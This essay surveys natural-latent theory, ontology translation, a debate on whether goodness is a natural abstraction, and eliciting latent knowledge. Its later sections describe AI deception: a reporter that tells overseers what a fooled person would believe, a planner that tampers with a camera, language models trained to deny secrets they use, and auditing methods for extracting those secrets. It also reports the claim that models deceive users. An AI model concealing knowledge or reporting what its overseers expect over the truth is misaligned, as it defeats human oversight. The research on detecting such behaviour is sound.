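If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the theorem applies in both directions, so each variable determines the other. They can differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

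The converse shows only that some permitted model would lose the other concepts. The proof uses a rather strange model, in which the hidden variable is a copy of the raw data. A realistic new model might preserve many of these concepts, though nothing guarantees it.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the errors for a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known.

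The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant. Carol can read it off the first batch exactly, but the second batch might have a different median if the coin is nearly fair. If she knows only the second batch, she lacks an average of 0.058 bits of information about the first median. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only for biases within 0.03 of one half. These are 6% of the possible values, and each leaves up to one bit of uncertainty.

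Their theorem uses the larger redundancy error for both batches, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If we count the errors separately, the first batch contributes nothing and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.041 bits by the usual bell-curve approximation, so this bound is fairly tight.

The median is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, she can still learn a lot about the second batch by seeing 900 heads in the first. By the same approximation, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median captures about 0.9 of them.

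A more detailed variable captures more of what the batches have in common but is less redundant. If Carol sorts the first batch's proportion of heads into ten equal bands, the batches share only about 1 more bit once she knows the band. But the second batch now leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the band, because the two batches can fall on different sides of any of the nine boundaries. Longer batches would allow finer bands but wouldn't remove this trade-off, since the finest bands worth using will always be about as wide as the remaining uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of rolls, which is reasonable if an error of about a bit is acceptable.

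### Concepts that are not natural latents

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent once we know that shared value. Few pairs of observables meet these conditions.

Two smoke detectors sit in a test room where there is a fire half the time. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The readings are independent given whether there is a fire, so "fire" mediates between them. But one reading leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a fire, so "fire" isn't redundant. Another agent could use the first detector's reading as its only hidden variable and predict both readings just as well, and nobody could recover "fire" exactly from that agent's model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that "fire" survives a change of model, even though someone who wants to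 prevent fires cares about that variable.

With 100 detectors in each of two groups, the majority in either group would almost always show whether there was a fire, and "fire" would be very nearly a natural latent. But if steam also sets off every detector, each group shows only that there is fire or steam, and "fire or steam" becomes the natural concept. The agent with the vault and camera went wrong in the same way.

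Some concepts depend on synergistic information, which a whole carries but its individual parts do not. A commenter on a related forum post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, asks how the theory can deal with it. For example, you can't tell whether a key fits a lock from the shape of the key alone or the shape of the lock alone. Whether the key fits therefore can't be a natural latent over the two, even though that is usually all the owner cares about.

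A concept can also be a natural latent in one setting and stop being one in another. In Armstrong's factory, the machine can tell from colour alone whether an object is a rube or a blegg, and it can also tell from shape alone. Given the kind of object, colour and shape are both fixed and therefore independent, so "rube or blegg" is an exact natural latent over them. If the machine moves to a place where all four combinations of colour and shape occur, the only variable it can work out from colour alone and also from shape alone is a constant. The theorem doesn't prevent this splintering, because it assumes that the two agents agree on the probabilities of the observables, and the move changes those probabilities.

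### Finding the function

For a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that some function of the new hidden variables gives the old concept, but it doesn't identify the function. In the exact case, a programmer with enough time could find it. For each value of the new hidden variables, the new model predicts which observations are likely, and applying the old rule f₁ to any of them gives the old concept's value. If the goal is to keep a gas at 20 °C, the programmer takes each state in the new model, generates a chunk of gas from it, and measures its temperature with the old rule. The observables anchor the translation, so it can't be flipped like the one in the corridor.

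To do this, the programmer needs the old rule in a form that works on raw observations, knowledge of which of the new model's variables do the mediating, and enough computing power. The theorem doesn't show how much computing power is needed, because it concerns how much information the variables contain, not how hard that information is to extract. If Bob's model stores the temperature in encrypted form, his variable still determines Alice's, but computing hers from his requires decrypting it.

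The approximate version has another weakness when an agent can act, because its errors are averages over the situations the agents expect. If the old concept is equally likely to have either of two values in one situation out of a million, this adds only a millionth of a bit to the error. But the agent may be able to make such situations common, as with Armstrong's furred cubes.

### Where to draw the line between observables

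Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, because different divisions pick out different concepts. If we cut one large diamond in half, each half reveals how the atoms are arranged and the proportion of carbon-13 in the material the crystal grew from. Both belong to the natural latent over the two halves. If X₁ and X₂ are instead diamonds from unrelated sources, each with its own proportion of carbon-13, they share only the arrangement of atoms.

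The programmers of a diamond maximizer would have to pick the second division, or one like it, to get the concept they meant. To do that, they would already need to know that where a diamond came from doesn't affect whether it is a diamond. This choice resembles the choice of terms that was a problem for Lewis's account of natural properties, although people may find it easier to say which two things they are comparing than which properties are fundamental.

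The number of parts matters even when the division is right. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables makes the bound on the error very loose, because the bound grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500.

### When the agents nearly agree

An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better, so its old and new predictions won't match exactly. The theorem can still apply if the two models agree on some pair of observables. For example, Newton's physics and Einstein's make nearly the same predictions for slow objects, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could build their concepts on whatever the old theory already predicts correctly. But *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 forum post by Wentworth and Lorell, shows that the theorem does not hold in general when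 the models agree only approximately.

In the counterexample, X₁ is a million-bit message sent into a channel, and X₂ is what comes out. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, and the other is almost certain that it outputs random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For the first agent, the natural latent is the whole message. For the second, it is a constant, because the input and output share no information. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but the first contains a million bits of information and the second none.

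Commenters under the post doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and that we would expect its readers to change their concepts drastically. The commenter thought a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each theory and give each a probability. This seems right as a description of learning, but it doesn't help an agent whose goal was to protect the message. Fifty bits of evidence could persuade it that there is nothing at the far end to protect, and a theorem about translation can't supply a replacement.

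The post offers a partial repair, in which each agent builds its hidden variable by drawing a new random value for each observable from the agent's own predictions given the other observables. In the counterexample, the agents still disagree about which values their hidden variables are likely to take, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message and the output. The authors proved a general bound of this kind but called it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

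### Extensions and an open question

One open question is how much the definition of redundancy can be relaxed. The 2025 paper requires each observable to determine the hidden variable. A weaker, "stochastic" version requires only that, once we know one observable, the other adds no information about the hidden variable. More variables qualify, but the guarantee of translation is less clean. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell claimed that wherever a variable of the weaker kind exists, one of the stronger kind exists too, with somewhat larger errors. Their proof had a fatal flaw, and the forum version of *Natural Latents* now describes the problem as open.

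The most developed extension is condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. It allows for many hidden variables, each contributing to a particular subset of the observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model of these points has one variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

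To score a model, we choose any subset of the points and add up the entropy of every hidden variable that contributes to it. The total can't be lower than the entropy of the subset, and the closer it comes, the better the score. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones can score perfectly on the full sequence, but it does badly on a late point alone, since describing that point requires all the ones before it. The model with clusters scores well on most subsets.

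If two models both have perfect scores, the variable that one assigns to any subset of the observations is a function of the variables that the other assigns to that subset and to the larger subsets containing it. Agreement between natural latents is the special case in which a single hidden variable contributes to every observation. The more general result should suit human concepts better, since "this dog", "poodle" and "dog" each summarise a different range of observations. But as *Condensation and relevance* points out, both theories assume that the agents already agree about a few given variables, such as instrument readings, and derive from this that they share more abstract concepts.

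### Is goodness a natural abstraction?

The gas and the coin are far from what people would want an AI to care about. In January 2026, Gabriel Alfour and davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) debated in *Is there a natural abstraction of good* whether capable minds will converge on the same concept of goodness. Davidad thinks they will. Alfour, who wants to slow down AI development, thinks that neither people nor machines have found any such concept.

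Davidad believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and correct them into a more coherent form. From about 2016 to 2023, he had expected strategic skill to develop without morality, because game-playing programs such as AlphaZero seemed to show that it could. In a companion interview, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals reports that Davidad now considers it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

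Alfour replied that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to use it to answer hard questions, such as which of two constitutions is better or how to treat abortion. Davidad answered that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour disagreed with both claims. He said that many people see moral weight from the beginning, and that survival is a poor dividing line because most babies couldn't survive without their parents either.

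Their disagreement isn't strong evidence against a natural concept, as people can disagree about a difficult sum. Davidad compared goodness to the integral in mathematics. The integral is a simple concept, but calculating integrals takes a collection of seemingly unrelated tricks, and he would expect aliens to have mostly the same ones. People found the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour answered that if morality were like this, there would by now be whole classes of solved moral problems and an accepted definition. Davidad offered the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as solved cases. Alfour thought that the many exceptions to these rights showed how little we understand them.

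They did agree on a few things that would count as progress. Alfour would be persuaded by reliable solutions to coordination problems, knowledge of how to raise children well, and answers to old moral disputes that became common knowledge. He would also accept a way of dividing morality into parts that made sense to people they both regarded as moral experts. Davidad made one of the few checkable claims in the debate, predicting that confusion about the classic dilemmas would be largely gone by 2032.

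The current evidence is harder to assess. Davidad said his confidence had returned partly through talking to language models about the subject, and acknowledged that this ought to make some people suspicious. Alfour argued that people unconsciously adjust to whatever they spend their time with, and that a model's answers depend heavily on the prompt and on who is asking. He also said the models regularly try to deceive him. Davidad agreed that they often deceive users, but attributed this to how companies train and instruct them. He compared them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam.

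Neither of them used the theorem about natural latents, and it gives davidad's position little support. To apply it, someone would have to say which two observables goodness mediates between and how each one reveals it. The moral judgments of two different people are an obvious choice, but goodness would then have to be redundant, meaning that it could be worked out from either person's judgments alone. That would not be possible if, as davidad thinks, the vast majority of people have not yet grasped what goodness is. The judgments of any two people do reveal whatever moral psychology people have in common, but an agent could learn that perfectly without learning what davidad means by good.

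Alfour thinks that most of what people have understood about goodness lies in how they have built their societies, and that no single person could reproduce that understanding. If so, goodness would be like the fit between a key and a lock, and reading each person's mind separately would not reveal it.

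## Can human answers single out the right translation?

When matching the structure of two models leaves several possible translation maps, people can label examples whose answers they know, and a program can keep the map that agrees with the labels. Armstrong's agent needed only one answer because its program had already narrowed the possibilities to two. For an unfamiliar world model, nothing has narrowed the possibilities this way, so the labels have to single out the right map from all those a learning program might find.

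*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem using the example of a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The vault with the camera was a simplified version of this example. A learned model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planning program searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people may not be able to tell whether a reassuring video comes from a good defence or from a trick that feeds the camera a false picture.

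The predictor has to keep track of the difference in some form to foresee that the camera would go on showing a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure, in the hope that the reporter would also answer honestly in harder cases.

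### Two reporters that fit every label

To see what this training might produce, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

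One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they lie inside the vault. This is a translation map like de Blanc's φ, except that it comes from labels. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. A few made-up cases show where their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" differ:

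| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless recording and takes it | It is there | No | Yes |
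| A hidden fault makes the camera show an empty vault | It is gone | Yes | No |

Careful people would label only the first three cases, and both reporters get those right. Adding some tampering to the training data doesn't help if the tampering is obvious. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the planner will again do well by choosing plans that end in a flawless recording.

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If somebody labels the flawless recording "yes", the human simulator still fits every label and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, having an AI point out what the labeller may have missed, and rechecking any example with an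 unusually large influence on the result. They think these measures could work, but their main worry is that even perfect labels don't separate the two reporters.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about when training on an evaluator's answers can produce an AI that imitates the evaluator. In its setup, the evaluator rewards an AI whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that does as well as possible in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that doesn't favor one AI with a perfect training score over another may still produce the imitator. In the paper's example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect without error. An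 AI could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The second theorem shows that an imitator is possible, but not how likely one is. It applies only when training does not favor one reporter over another with the same score. So the two ways to avoid this problem are to find labels for harder cases or to find a reason besides the labels to prefer the direct translator.

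### Labels for harder cases

One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator's plan exploits flaw 9. An observer who studies the video and the actions thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is sound. The operator labels the camera as compromised, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

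But the operator can use only ideas that people have. A reporter could match every label the operator writes by simulating an ideal observer who checks for all hundred flaws before answering. This reporter would fail if the planner found an attack that nobody could have thought of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors unknown to physicists.

AI assistants could teach people more, so that operators could label stranger attacks. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and as helpful as possible. Their counterexample is that this teaching may take too much computation. Training a network finds whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone understands it, while science proceeds by steps that people can follow. In their example, a system that could both predict the shapes of proteins and explain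 why each one folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which would only predict the shapes. They want a method that takes only a little more computation than the predictor itself, and within that limit human understanding may never catch up.

A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the world model that would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But the best model may have no variable for diamonds. People using it could predict the video very well without knowing how to label anything else. Like AIXI's programmers, they would have an accurate model in unfamiliar terms.

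Christiano and colleagues call this part of the problem ontology identification, and in 2021 they couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They thought the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, much as we might recognise ourselves in the code of a simulation of our universe. But they wanted an account of how people would recognise it in any model, and didn't have one.

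### Reasons to prefer the translator

Training could instead penalise a feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. Size is a natural candidate, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a rule for each concept. This works if the predictor is small, but the translator's rules get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed.

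Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell, but the people see only counts of live cells, from which they infer objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally at speed 1. The translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, while the simulator stores only the people's rules for how objects behave. The object of size 5 is a glider, which fits in a 3 by 3 square, so its pattern takes at most 9 bits. The pattern of an object that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square could take up to a million bits, but the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1" would stay the same length. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

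Penalizing computing time looks more promising. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video back to its causes. But the simulator's work depends only on the size of the human model. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even a simple translation rule that consults many of them will be slow. The penalty would succeed only if the training questions were easy to translate but too hard to answer quickly from the human model. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a set of questions, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the others.

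Training could also penalise a reporter for reading the last things that the predictor computes, because the simulator needs the finished video. Suppose a thief hides a theft behind a fake screen that later tears. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait to find out whether the screen tears. But rewarding early answers also rewards a bad shortcut. Suppose a skilled thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is done, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not certain that it is safe. A reporter that answers "yes" when it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer before the translator does.

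A translator also works with only one predictor, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. If "the diamond is in the vault" corresponds to variables 38 and 187 being equal in one predictor, the same rule will give nonsense in another. So the training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could get round this by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. The description would be short if the predictor applied the same few laws of physics to every atom.

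### Checking answers against one another

The most elaborate proposal compares a reporter's answers across many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops them. Usually there is a 1% chance that the system stops the robber and a 1% chance that its actions tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems safe. Some plans have a property, X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. For these plans, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance because it has learned that X corrupts the camera. People see nothing special in X and still give tampering a 1% chance.

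In these cases, the translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two are independent. The video shows a diamond in about half the cases. A person would find tampering and a safe diamond equally good explanations of that video, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases. It reports both in at most 0.5%, since either one is enough to explain the video, whereas independent events would occur together about 6% of the time. A person who noticed this gap would have some reason to distrust the reporter.

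But a dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. It would have to know which way people's expectations were wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues answer that a model twice the size of the human model might expose the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, running that smaller model many times would still take much less computation than translating. They describe their general argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight".

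One approach they were more excited about resembles Lewis's definitions by role. The programmers would specify that diamond is a rare configuration of quarks, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. Training would then search for a function of the predictor's variables that fits everything else people know about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to pick out diamond, so this function could be simpler than one that simulates a person. The difficulty is specifying the permitted functions so that they exclude the human simulator, which fits what people believe about diamonds extremely well.

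These counterexamples show only that a method could fail, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible predictor that defeats it, because they fear that methods which work on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards. A critic on an online forum suspected that the counterexamples were like the theorems that no learning algorithm is best on every conceivable problem, which are true but rarely matter to engineers. Somebody replied that engineers can ignore those theorems because they have often seen learning succeed on real problems, whereas there was no comparable evidence about translation between ontologies. That seems a fair reason to keep worrying, but not to assume that the methods will fail.

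### Where would the information come from?

Another forum post, written in response to the 2021 report, discusses what would follow if somebody succeeded. It defines an "automated ontology identifier" as a method with two guarantees. Given correct labels for an easy set of cases, the method must find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, which rules out one that has only memorised the labels.

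Because the reporter never wrongly says "yes", its new "yes" must be correct, so the programmers can add that case to the labels and run the method again. If the true answer is "yes" in 100 cases and people can recognise 20 of them, at most 80 more rounds will find the rest. With infinitely many cases, the post doesn't prove that the process ever finishes, but it could only stop at a reporter that is right about everything. The argument assumes that the programmers can always find a predictor whose internal state contains, in a simple form, the answer to one more case.

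The authors doubt this because some of those cases seem to depend on what people value. They imagine turning a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work perfectly, but it starves because it can't use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog does it no harm, and a mirrored diamond is as good as any other. Labels from people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not show that reflection matters for dogs but not for diamonds. To extend "healthy" correctly to the mirrored dog, the method would need information about what people want from dogs. It seems to need the same information to recognize that it should stop short of that case.

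They conclude that no method can give both guarantees from a limited set of labels, but they have no formal proof. They don't deny that people could study a model piece by piece and find their concepts in it.

One commenter answered that the information comes from the assumptions, because a method that can always take one more step and never makes a mistake has the complete answer built into its definition. The authors accepted this but thought a critic should say which assumption to give up: that every case has a true answer, that the method can go beyond its labels, or that its "yes" is always safe.

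The commenter would not require the reporter to give the true answer in every case. If somebody takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter could answer "ambiguous" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and still solve some hard cases that have a clear answer. A planner searching for plans that get a clear "yes" could then avoid the ambiguous cases without anyone having to settle them.

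Another commenter thought the meaning of "case" shifts during the argument. At first the term excludes situations where the question has no clear answer, such as when the diamond becomes dust, but the puzzle about values depends on such situations. If they count as cases, it is much less plausible that a suitable predictor always exists, and the strange conclusion merely reflects a strange assumption.

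This second objection seems to defeat the argument as it stands, but the dog remains a problem for the proposal to answer "ambiguous". The people who wrote the labels would think "Is the dog healthy?" was a clear question with the answer "yes". A predictor that has learned enough about biology would predict that the dog will starve, and one that has learned enough about people would predict their distress, but something still has to connect these predictions to the word "healthy".

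Christiano and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by asking why things look as they do. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. People may disagree about what counts as "the same chair" in odd cases, but it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The researchers hope that a reporter which reliably rejects such false explanations would be enough to keep people safe while they work out the harder questions. This test might flag the mirrored dog, since it looks healthy for a reason its owner wouldn't recognise. It might also flag a harmless operation that the owner didn't understand.

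### Models that keep a secret

Experiments can check whether a method reads out what a model knows, provided that the researchers know the answer in advance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to develop Christiano and colleagues' approach in this way. More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

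| Model | What it knows | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters) | A secret word, such as "gold", about which it gives hints | 300 conversations |
| User Gender (Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters) | Whether the user is male or female, which shapes its advice | 500 questions and answers |
| Secret Side Constraint (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | An encoded instruction in its prompt, which it follows | 43,000 examples |

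The word never appeared in the Taboo model's training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. For the two smaller datasets, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, because narrow training can leave traces that make a secret unrealistically easy to find. They then confirmed that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

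A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. It had one guess at the word, one at the user's gender, and five at the instruction. Some techniques only required sending text to the model with the secret. For example, the researchers could start its answer with a statement that it was about to reveal its secret, then let it continue. They could also have it write the user's side of the conversation, where it might not hide the secret. Other techniques read the model's internal state. The "logit lens" converts the activations of a middle layer into the words the model is closest to producing at that point, and a sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret.

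Writing the start of the model's answer worked best in all three settings. The techniques that read the model's internal state also consistently improved the auditor's guesses, but by less.

These results help with catching a model that conceals something, but they don't test the case where the auditor and the model have different ontologies. Both have the concepts "gold" and "female", so the auditor doesn't have to find what corresponds to them in the model. The most successful technique gets the model to output the word itself, and the logit lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary. A predictor with no variable for diamonds would have no such word to output. The false answers also arise differently, because these models learned to give false answers about information they had, whereas the human simulator copies the beliefs of a person who has been fooled.

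The theorems of Friedl and colleagues leave out the same difficulty. They assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. So imitation is possible even without an ontological crisis. Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty would mean if a question were about a variable that matched nothing in the AI's model, but leave this to future work.

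*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to imitate evaluators. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying reliability. After training, the developers ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping to draw on knowledge the model has that ordinary evaluators can't check. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that probes can find truth-related directions in a network's activations without labels. But the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training to an ideal one that wasn't. The ideal evaluator could be somebody who knows what is in the vault or somebody who never misses a detail in the video, and training on increasingly careful observers is consistent with either.

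Researchers could run a more direct test in the Game of Life. They could train a network on the cells, have people who see only the counts label the objects they recognise, and train a reporter on those labels. Because the researchers can see the cells, they would know the right answer even when the people labelling were fooled, and could check which of the two reporters the training had produced.
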